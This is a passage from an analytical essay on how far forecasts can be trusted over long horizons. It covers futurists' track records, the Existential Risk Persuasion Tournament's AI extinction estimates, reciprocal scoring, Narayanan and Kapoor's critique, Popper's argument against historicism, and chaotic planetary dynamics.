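Few of the old forecasters said how confident they were, so we can't check the calibration of most of them. We also usually lack a baseline for judging how hard their predictions were. A forecaster can build a good record from easy predictions, such as that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. Muehlhauser adds that most of these exercises gave forecasters little reason to try hard, since nobody seems to have planned to check the answers.

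Open Philanthropy funded a new study to avoid some of these problems, but the study introduced others. Its graders treated every prediction as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 prediction described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The graders marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. A 1978 prediction said that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would be in registered employment in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but the graders marked the prediction wrong because the rate had reached 55% in 1985.

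### Are futurists any good?

Two assessments of futurists' predictions in 2022 reached very different conclusions. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, argued that their record is respectable enough for us to take forecasts about advanced AI seriously. He had asked the research group Arb to grade predictions that the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein made in their non-fiction, looking at least 30 years ahead.

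| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Hit rate, leaving out ambiguous cases | Hit rate, counting them as misses | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Asimov's successes include a 1964 prediction that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read books, but he also wrongly expected cars to hover. Heinlein's successes include the prediction that there would be no time travel.

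The software engineer Dan Luu graded a different group, starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Linch (2022), who shared Luu's work in *Dan Luu: Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, described their record as "overall quite bad". Luu couldn't grade most of the people on the list because their predictions were too few, too vague or too far in the future. Of those he could grade, the inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% of his predictions right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%.

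The choice of people explains some of this difference. Karnofsky picked novelists partly because they were famous for their stories rather than for being right, whereas many on Luu's list made their names with bold claims about the future. But the strictness of the grading can matter as much. An admirer of Kurzweil reported that 86% of his predictions had come true, while Luu graded the list the admirer cited and got 7%. Luu scored nine predictions by the programmer Steve Yegge at about 50% as written, but would have given them seven or eight out of nine if they only had to be roughly right.

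The difficulty of the predictions matters too. Luu notes that the economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, largely by betting against people who made rash claims. That shows good judgement, but a forecaster using this strategy won't predict a big change until it is already very likely.

Karnofsky and Luu also want different things from a track record. Karnofsky admits that he has no clear benchmark for a "fine" record, and asks whether thoughtful people sometimes get non-obvious predictions right, which they do. He thinks forecasts about AI deserve attention if there is even a fair chance that they are as good as Asimov's. Luu wants to know which methods we can rely on, and finds that people with detailed knowledge of a subject do better than people who apply one big idea to everything. His examples of success are less convincing than his examples of failure, because he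 chose the successes from memory.

A hit rate of 40% or 50% is compatible with both views, and neither gives us a probability for the next prediction. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 technology forecasts for the year 2000, and a later assessment judged about 45% of them accurate. Muehlhauser reads the two men as having been 90–95% confident. If they had given every forecast 90%, their Brier score would have been 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% each time. Karnofsky replies that we can separate the overconfidence from the ability to think of interesting things that might well happen. This is a reasonable defence of the futurists, but it doesn't support a high probability such as Soares's 90%.

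### Which forecasts last longest?

Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 and 2019 allow an unusually direct comparison between ten-year and 20-year forecasts. Graders found that about half of the ten-year predictions that could be called true or false were true. For the 20-year predictions, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Some of the difference may be because he made bolder predictions for 2019.

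Forecasts tend to stay accurate for longer when the thing they describe changes slowly. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the atmosphere in 2000 at 380 parts per million, and the true figure was about 370. Both quantities are large totals, and each year adds little to them. By contrast, a party can lose its parliamentary majority in a day, and Muehlhauser suggests that nobody can predict better than chance which party will hold a majority two elections from now.

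Slow change isn't enough, though, since borders also change slowly and the skill in forecasting them had largely gone after 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear forecasters had better theories to work with. A country can't build a bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, and this takes years and leaves traces. They think a handful of questions might reproduce most of the experts' forecasts, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is at stake, and whether allies or sanctions could change its mind. We know of no comparable list of requirements for a border to move. (Some physical systems stay predictable for far longer than either.)

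David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt discuss longer-range forecasts in "What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?", a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). According to *Bridging Data and Humanity*, an essay written in response, they argue that nonlinear dynamics and incomplete data are among the obstacles to forecasting events decades or centuries ahead. We can start keeping better records today, but if a small disturbance can change a system's course, better records may let us forecast only a little further ahead.

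When a forecast gets less reliable, a sensible forecaster should move towards the base rate. Suppose that past job-training schemes raised incomes after 20 years by 2% on average, and an economist predicts that a new one will raise them by 10%. In the simplest model, with bell-shaped uncertainty, the weight on her prediction is

$$w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

where σ² measures how much the schemes' true effects vary and τ² measures how noisy her predictions are. If the two are equal, we should expect 6%. If the noise is nine times larger, we should expect 2.8%, which is barely more than we would have said without her. (These figures are invented.)

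When forecasters' skill runs out, they can fall back on a base rate if they have one. We have seen enough training schemes and borders to say how they usually turn out, but we have no base rate for superintelligences. Someone who gives up on forecasting what a superintelligence would value can fall back only on their prior.

### From 25 years to 100 million

Tetlock and colleagues tried to extend their results by fitting a curve to the way the scores worsened:

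$$\text{Brier score}(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/\alpha)^{-\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the horizon in years, α is the horizon at which the score reaches 0.5, and β controls the shape of the curve. In their projections, the nuclear experts still easily beat someone who always says 50% when forecasting 100 years ahead, while the border forecasters fall to that level just after 50 years.

Projections like this are very sensitive to small errors. A curve of this form drawn through the nuclear experts' scores at five and 25 years, 0.02 and 0.05, also matches their score at ten years. It reaches 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, after nearly 600 years. But those two scores are rounded to two decimal places, and depending on the unrounded values, the curve could reach 0.25 after anywhere from about 200 years to more than 4,000.

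Over much longer periods the curve stops making sense. It keeps rising towards 1, the score of someone who is certain and wrong every time, although a forecaster who knew nothing could stay at 0.25. Another simple model also fits what happened over 25 years but gives the opposite result. If the borders in the study keep changing at the same rate, with 23% changing every 25 years, more than 99.9% will have changed at least once within 1,000 years. Anyone could then get a nearly perfect score by predicting that they would all change, whereas a curve through the border forecasters' own scores reaches about 0.64 by that time.

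Asimov made his predictions for 2014 fifty years in advance, and there is no large set of graded forecasts made more than a century ahead. Fifty years is half a millionth of 100 million years, the sort of timescale on which Soares thinks humans might meet aliens. That is like watching something for one second and predicting what it will be doing 23 days later. People can sometimes do that if they know what kind of thing they are watching. To do it for the far future, we would need a model that we have reason to trust over the whole period, such as Soares's idea that a superintelligence could take control early and keep its goals forever. The forecasting record gives us some idea of how well people predict the next few decades, but we can't use it to check whether that model is right.

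## Does forecasting skill carry over to events without precedent?

Some forecasters have good records on elections, wars and prices, so people also ask them about events that have never happened. In 2022 a group of them gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. AI experts in the same study gave 3%. Nobody can check either estimate yet, and nobody could check it after an extinction. The forecasters' record is therefore a reason to trust their estimate over the experts' only if skill at questions with known answers carries over to a question like this.

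The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasting skill doesn't carry over to events without precedent. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent disaster.

### Three ways to defend a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that a probability estimate needs justification. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, people would ask for evidence. They think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in basically three ways: by pointing to past cases, by deducing the probability from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. They argue that all three fail for extinction by AI.

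Car insurers can estimate risk well from past cases. An insurer's estimate might change by 20% depending on which drivers it uses as the reference class, but it can tolerate that variation. Politics is harder, though Philip Tetlock has defended the method there too. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, for example, but a forecaster could estimate the chance of a Greek exit from how often negotiations fail or how often countries withdraw from international agreements. To estimate the risk of extinction by AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main uncertainties are whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, and that none of these cases helps resolve them.

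They accept that this is a difference of degree, since no reference class is perfect. But that concession weakens their conclusion a little, because a poor reference class is still weak evidence. It may not help us choose between 0.4% and 3%, but it may still give us some reason to doubt a figure such as 99%.

Forecasters can sometimes derive a probability from a theory instead of from past cases. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a jewel hidden in one of them. Real events rarely fit such a simple model, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that asteroid impacts come close. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. Researchers can then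 use data from nuclear tests and some assumptions from physics to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture worldwide.

The method works for asteroids because they are a purely physical system. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of the computing power a human-level system would need, based on the assumption that it must do about as many computations as a brain. Even if that estimate were right, it would not help predict whether people would lose control of the system. Other writers multiply the probabilities of a chain of steps leading to disaster, but then the probability of each step needs its own justification.

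Narayanan and Kapoor add that any model might be wrong, and that no model can give the probability of its own failure. The second point is true, but engineers can allow for failure by looking at how often similar models have failed. We can't do this for AI extinction because we have no collection of similar models that anyone has checked.

A good record can justify trusting a forecaster's judgement without an explanation, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this has been invaluable in geopolitics. But we wouldn't believe someone with an excellent record on elections who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction caused by AI is just as far from anything forecasters have practised on. They also argue that scoring can't catch people who exaggerate rare risks, and that long-range forecasts take too long to score, although they accept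 that researchers might get around the delay.

They limit their conclusion to public policy. They don't object to these forecasts as an academic exercise or as an aid to private decisions, and they largely agree with Scott Alexander that nothing is wrong in principle with giving a unique event a probability. Of the four tests, they think the numbers fail the third and fourth, because no one has shown that the method is calibrated and other people have no good reason to adopt the result.

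### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a tournament that they consider the best exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger, ran it from June to October 2022. It had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI and the rest in biological, nuclear, climate or general risks. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, wrote out their reasons, and debated the other side's.

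*The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Alexander's blog, explains that most of the prize money was for things other than predicting extinction, such as persuading other participants or forecasting smaller disasters that might come first. This partly avoids the usual problem with bets on the end of the world, which is that nobody can collect if it happens.

The table gives median forecasts from Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the institute. Extinction means a population below 5,000. The last two rows come from a later survey that only some tournament participants answered, and the row above them gives the same people's tournament forecasts for comparison. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or that transform the world as much as if they could.

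| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| The same, among the fifth of each group who best predicted others' forecasts | 0.088% | 0.24% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100, survey respondents only | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
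| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The medians hide a lot of disagreement within each group. The middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

Among the survey's respondents, the AI experts' median forecast in the tournament had been about nine times the superforecasters'. When both groups assumed that AGI arrives by 2070, the experts' median was six times as high, so different views about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. When they considered another century for things to go wrong, it was little more than twice as high. Some of the dispute may therefore be about how quickly a catastrophe would follow AGI. This evidence is thin, because only 23 experts answered and the survey defined extinction less carefully than the tournament had.

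Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. Some participants later blamed fatigue and the slow written format. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so participants may also have had fewer opposing arguments to answer by the end.

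The institute then brought together a smaller group of 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to look for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. The worried side gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical side gave 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor note that much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. If so, near-term news about AI may not bring the two sides together.

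The mix of participants also matters. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people worried about AI risk are more likely to become experts on it or to forecast it. The tournament supports this more for experts than for forecasters. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement many of whose members work on AI risk, compared with 9% of its superforecasters.

The wording of the question can matter even more. When the organisers surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in a million", put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Superforecasters are more used to small probabilities and would probably be more consistent, but nobody tested this in the tournament.

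### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

For questions about years after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing skilled forecasters into two groups and rewarding each person for coming close to the other group's median. If you think the other group is careful and well informed, your best guess about their answer should be your best guess about the truth. You also get your score in days, even for questions about the next century.

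The method can go wrong if people settle on a lazy answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero, all copy 100 million from a quick search, or all do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. In each case nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The lazy answers are ruled out if everyone knows that at least one of them will do the serious modelling, and if they expect anyone who does it to reach the same number.

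A more formal version of the argument gives each forecaster the payoff

$$U = -\alpha(f-\theta)^2 - \pi(f-\bar f)^2 - C(e)$$

where *f* is her forecast, θ is the truth, *f̄* is the average forecast, and *C(e)* is the cost of her effort. The weights α and π show how much she cares about the truth and about the prize. Each forecaster receives a noisy signal that is right on average, and more effort makes the signal more precise. Under these assumptions, her best move is to report what her signal tells her.

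This argument depends mostly on the assumption that the signals are right on average. Suppose everyone has read the same misleading arguments, so that their signals centre on θ + *b* instead of θ. Each forecaster still does best by reporting her signal, and they win just as much by agreeing on the wrong number. Reciprocal scoring can reduce careless and random errors, but it can't reveal an error that everyone shares. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more effort brings anyone closer to the truth about AI extinction. They also expect future forecasters to start from the tournament's published medians, which would bring forecasts closer together even if nobody had learned anything new.

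In June 2021 Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online. Each person forecast ten outcomes less than four weeks ahead, including Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly split people into three groups. They told the first that prizes would depend on the real outcomes, the second that prizes would depend on matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third that prizes would go to people drawn at random. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes people considered possible, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

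This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try. But anyone can look up last week's oil price, so the participants had a shared source of good information. We can't infer from the experiment what happens when no such source exists.

In the tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted those of the experts and superforecasters. An expert could forecast 3% herself and correctly predict that superforecasters would say about 0.4%, without penalty. The people who were best at predicting others tended to give lower estimates of risk, and Hadshar considers it plausible that they deserve more weight. However, superforecasters did better at this only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Only five AI experts were in the top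 fifth of their group.

Predictions about other people's answers are also easy to misreport. Someone may expect 30% of a panel to choose an answer that she herself thinks has a 5% chance of being right. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its introduction to a long-running panel survey on AI, after a critic showed that it had misdescribed a question asking for this kind of prediction.

### What the first results showed

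By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute analysed them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised the findings in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat a rule that always predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

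Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts had given 8.6%. Across this and three other benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

If we treat the Olympiad result as a test of the two groups' views about the speed of AI progress, Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds in the experts' favour by 8.6/2.3, or nearly four. This doesn't mean we should trust the experts about extinction too, because someone can expect AI to improve quickly and still think that people will keep control of it.

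The climate questions give another reason to be cautious about the AI results, which may partly reflect a general tendency among experts to expect rapid progress in their own field. Experts expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated, by more than superforecasters did, how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, but this made them more accurate only about AI.

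The institute also checked whether people with better short-range records held different views about the risks by 2100. It found correlations close to zero for all the risks it examined. This doesn't prove that short-range skill is useless for long-range questions, because the accuracy scores came from only 38 questions and most participants had similar scores. But we can't use the participants' records in this tournament to choose between 0.38% and 3%.

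The experts on the institute's newer panel may be making the same mistake about progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026), the institute judged from recent benchmark results that its median expert was still substantially underestimating AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by June 2026, assuming AGI arrives this century and defining it demandingly, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had tended to be more sceptical than experts of fast progress.

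Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting milestones like these because the forecasts can be checked against outcomes, which lets forecasters build a track record. They also wrote that if we had to rely on either group's risk estimates, we should prefer the superforecasters', since trained forecasters have tended to outperform specialists. The 2025 results weaken that argument, at least for AI, where the specialists did better.

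### Can scoring catch someone who exaggerates rare risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about rare events is easier to test, because it is mathematical. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true chance of everything they forecast. These chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true chance. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true chance is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor say we would have to score around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to have a 95% chance of seeing F come out ahead. They conclude that nobody could detect G's exaggeration in practice.

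They calculated their figures as if F and G answered different questions. F is only slightly better, and on only one question in a hundred, while luck affects each score separately on all the others. But people in a tournament answer the same questions. F and G would give identical forecasts on 99% of them, so luck on those questions would affect both scores equally.

The calculation for that case is our own. Take an event whose true chance *p* is below G's minimum, ε = 0.01, and let *o* be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. G's Brier score exceeds F's by

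$$d = (\varepsilon - o)^2 - (p - o)^2$$

The expected value of *d* is (ε − *p*)², which averages ε²/3, or about 0.000033 per question, over all chances between 0 and 1%. The standard deviation of *d*, which measures the luck, is about √(ε³/3), or 0.00058, 17 times as large. But F's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of questions *n*, while the luck grows only with √*n*, so F has a 95% chance of being ahead once √*n*/17.3 reaches about 1.64, which takes roughly 800 questions.

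That calculation uses a bell curve, which is slightly too generous here because most of the luck comes from the handful of rare events that happen. Allowing for this gives these results:

| Scoring rule | Narayanan and Kapoor, different questions | Same questions, total | Of which true chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | about 100,000,000 | about 140,000 | about 1,400 |
| Brier | about 1,000,000,000,000 | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |

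An organiser who asked only about rare events could skip the other 99% of the questions. A large tournament could ask a thousand questions over several years, though that is a lot.

Larger overestimates take fewer events to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare a forecaster who gives AI extinction a 1% chance with one who gives it a one-in-a-million chance. Suppose the two disagreed in the same way about 300 independent events, and none happened. If each event had a 1% chance, the probability that none would happen is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Equally strong evidence against a 0.01% forecast would require about 30,000 events with none happening.

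So scoring can catch people who exaggerate rare risks, provided they exaggerate many risks we can check. But a forecaster might be accurate about a thousand unlikely coups, epidemics and bank failures and still exaggerate the danger from AI, because her views on AI depend on different arguments. Scoring also works only if the events are fairly independent, but a single war or financial crisis can cause many unlikely events at once. The tournament has produced 38 answers so far, mostly about benchmarks and technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about reference classes still holds, although their statistical objection is much weaker than they thought.

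They also suspect that scoring rules push forecasts upwards. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who put 0% on an event that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster will report the top of her range. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, a proper scoring rule rewards her for reporting the mean of the range. If she considers one in a million, one in 10,000 and one in 100 equally plausible, the mean is about 0.34%, far above the middle value of 0.01%. She should also use the mean for a bet, because the highest of the three possibilities accounts for nearly all the risk.

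### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments need a better reason to act than private forecasters do. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify, the people who lose out can reasonably ask for an explanation, and a number based on someone's intuition isn't one. Narayanan and Kapoor also think officials misread the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. They consider that about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

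Differences between small probabilities of extinction matter because so many lives are at stake. With eight billion people alive, a 3% chance means 240 million expected deaths, a 0.38% chance means 30 million, and a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000. An expensive safety programme could be well worth the money at the first two probabilities and a waste of money at the third. If nobody can show which estimate is closest, a government that simply picks one is letting the forecaster decide its policy.

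Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help across a range of possible risks, even if the risk from AI were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could know this if the risks are so uncertain. The question is fair, because a claim that a policy raises the risk needs evidence just as a claim about the size of the risk does. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That political principle is defensible, but someone might instead think developers should have to show that a dangerous product is safe, and the unreliability of the forecasts doesn't settle who is right.

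People who disagree about a probability can also agree about what to do. The tournament asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different existential risks. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of the risk (0.38% and 3%) differed by a factor of eight. They didn't have to settle which estimate was right to make this decision, though they may have agreed partly because people who join such a tournament already care about these risks.

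For most laws, the government also needs to know how much the law would change the risk. Comparing two conditional forecasts can give the wrong answer, as Karger, Monrad and colleagues explain with the example of face masks. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still predict more Covid deaths if the government requires them than if it doesn't, because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. The researchers therefore asked forecasters to suppose that a policy began immediately and everything else stayed the same. A similar question about AI would be more useful to a legislator than an overall probability of extinction, although the answer would be no easier to check.

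Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters should report what they actually believe and leave policymakers to decide how much caution the stakes justify. They reject the view, held by some people who worry about extinction, that forecasters should lean towards higher numbers because underestimating the risk would be the worse mistake. They would rather teach officials about small probabilities than inflate forecasts for those who ignore every risk below 1%. If forecasts were inflated, officials would have to guess how much of each number was belief and how much was advocacy.

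## Does new knowledge make the distant future unpredictable in principle?

Narayanan and Kapoor object that forecasters lack good evidence about AI, which leaves open the possibility of finding some. The philosopher Karl Popper made a stronger claim. He argued that nobody could ever forecast the long-run course of history, because it depends on discoveries that people haven't made yet. He summed up the argument in five statements in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957):

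1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So no science of history can forecast events as theoretical physics does.
5. "Historicism", Popper's name for the search for laws or trends that show where history is heading, therefore has an impossible aim.

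The argument depends mostly on the second statement, which Popper found convincing in itself because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If a physicist could write out the theory that her successors will publish in 2100, she would already have discovered it.

Popper was arguing against a political doctrine he had believed for a time. Communists had told him that socialism was bound to come, and that anyone who knew this had a duty to help bring it about. He later contrasted such "unconditional prophecies" with the conditional predictions of science, which are about what will happen under certain conditions. His argument allows conditional predictions about society, including those of economists, and it applies to historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge influences them.

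Vaden Masrani uses the argument against longtermism, the view that what we should do now depends mainly on its effects in the far future. In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, he argues that longtermists are modern historicists. Like earlier historicists, he says, they claim to know roughly where history is going and treat present suffering as less urgent than getting there safely.

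### Does the argument rule out probabilities?

Popper's second statement is most convincing when it concerns the content of a discovery. But we can often say something about a discovery without knowing its content. A drug company doesn't know what its next trial will show, but if one in ten similar drugs has worked, it can reasonably give the drug being tested a 10% chance of working.

Bayes' theorem even has a version of Popper's point built into it. Take the astronomer from the first section, who gives a planet a 10% chance of carrying life before she looks for a certain gas. If she finds the gas, her credence will rise to 64%, and if she doesn't, it will fall to about 2%. She can't know today which of these she will believe tomorrow. But she expects to find the gas with a probability of 12.5%, and the average of her possible future credences is the credence she has now:

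$$0.125 \times 0.64 + 0.875 \times 0.023 \approx 0.10$$

Her 10% already allows for what she might learn, so her ignorance of tomorrow's result is no objection to it.

However, the astronomer knew what she might find. Someone living in 1200 couldn't have given the internet any probability, because they had no concept of it. They could have considered a vaguer claim, such as that people would one day send messages faster than a horse can carry them. The further ahead we look, the more of our claims have to be this vague, and the harder it is to say what evidence bears on them.

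Popper's argument therefore gives us a reason to doubt that anyone has a calibrated method for producing credences about the far future, since methods that worked before a major discovery may fail after it. The argument doesn't make such credences meaningless or incoherent.

The argument also counts against confident denials. Masrani describes "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as a completely nonsensical prediction. But if nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, nobody can predict that researchers won't discover how to build AGI, so on Popper's premises the opposite prediction is no better.

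### Laws and trends

Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that Popper's argument would also rule out planning for climate change. He considered forecasting misaligned AI harder than forecasting the climate in 2100, but the same kind of problem.

Masrani replies that climate forecasts rely on laws while AI forecasts rely on trends. The laws of gravity hold everywhere and always, so astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061. But trends stop, so a child who is one foot tall after a year and two feet tall after two years will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. Masrani thinks people make the same mistake of extending a trend too far when they project the falling price of computing power until a computer as powerful as a brain becomes affordable.

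The distinction is useful, but it doesn't separate climate forecasting from AI forecasting. Scientists can use physics to estimate roughly how much a given quantity of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, but they can't calculate how much people will emit in 2070, which depends partly on technologies that haven't been invented. They therefore make a separate forecast for each of several levels of emissions. An AI researcher can do the same by forecasting what would follow if computing power kept getting cheaper for twenty years. Both kinds of forecast are compatible with Popper's argument. The AI forecast is weaker because nothing comparable to the physics of carbon dioxide links cheap computing to the goals an AI system would have.

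Masrani also criticises how the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimate the number of people who could live in the future. In one of their scenarios, 10²⁵ people per century live across the Milky Way for 10¹¹ centuries, which makes 10³⁶ lives. He calls this extrapolating a trend without limit. That seems unfair as a criticism of the multiplication, which only gives the size of the scenario. But anyone who bases a decision on the 10³⁶ lives also needs a probability that a civilisation will last for ten trillion years, which can't be extrapolated from any trend.

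### What chaos does to a forecast

The planets obey known laws, yet nobody can predict where they will be in a billion years. Their motion is chaotic, which means that a tiny error in measuring where they are now grows exponentially. If the error starts at δ₀ and multiplies by *e* (about 2.72) in every period of length τ, then after a time *t* it will be

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0\, e^{t/\tau}$$

Let Δ be the largest error we can accept. Rearranging the formula gives the prediction horizon *T*, the time until the error reaches Δ:

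$$T = \tau \ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

For the inner planets, τ is about five million years. *Dynamic stability of the Solar System* (2015) gives the example of a one-millimetre error that grows to the distance between the Earth and the Sun in 163 million years. Because the horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error, measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend it by only about 35 million years. According to *On the Dynamical Stability of the Solar System* (2008), a shift of 150 metres in the Earth's position 500 million years from now corresponds to an error of about 10⁻⁴² metres today. That is millions of times smaller than the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect present theories of space to break down.

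In practice, the limit comes sooner. Jacques Laskar's *Is the Solar System stable?* (2012) puts it at a few tens of millions of years. But astronomers can still estimate how likely the planets are to collide. For *Existence of collisional trajectories of Mercury, Mars and Venus with the Earth* (2009), Laskar and Gastineau ran about 2,500 simulations of the next five billion years, each compatible with what astronomers know about the Solar System today. *Mercury, Mars, Venus and the Earth* (2009), a summary from Laskar's institute, IMCCE, reports that Mercury's orbit became greatly stretched in about 1% of the runs. In several of those, Mercury hit Venus or the Sun. In one, the disturbance spread to all four inner planets after 3.4 billion years.

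With about 25 such cases out of 2,500, chance alone could easily move the estimate between 0.8% and 1.2%. Later work has made the estimate more secure. Abbot, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics*, pooled 9,601 simulations and found that the logarithm of the frequency of instability rises in a straight line between 1.3 and 5 billion years from now, which suggests that a single mechanism operates throughout that period.

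Chaos therefore rules out an exact forecast but still allows a meaningful probability. It even makes that probability depend less on the prior. Nobody knows exactly where the planets are within the margin of error, but nearby starting points soon lead to such different paths that any smooth prior over those points should give about the same answer.

Even so, the 1% depends on the model. Most of the earlier simulations treated the Solar System as isolated. In *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, Kaib and Raymond (2025) added the stars that will pass nearby and found that these raise the odds of Mercury becoming unstable by about 50–80%. That would turn an estimate of 0.8–1% into roughly 1.2–1.8%, so correcting even this serious omission would not double the estimate. Kaib and Raymond also found a 0.2% chance that the Earth will hit another planet or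 leave the Solar System. Their simulations leave out giant gas clouds, whose effect on the planets is still unknown.

We have nothing like this for AI or aliens. Laskar and Gastineau could count outcomes because every run followed tested laws and started from measured positions. If we simulated ten thousand civilisations that build superintelligence, we would have to make up the rules for how they behave, and the percentage that ended badly would depend on those rules. Astronomers also know which quantities to track, namely the positions and velocities of a few bodies. In a forecast about technology, a discovery can add things that nobody had thought of tracking, which is the part of Popper's argument that chaos doesn't capture.

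### Limits on any technology

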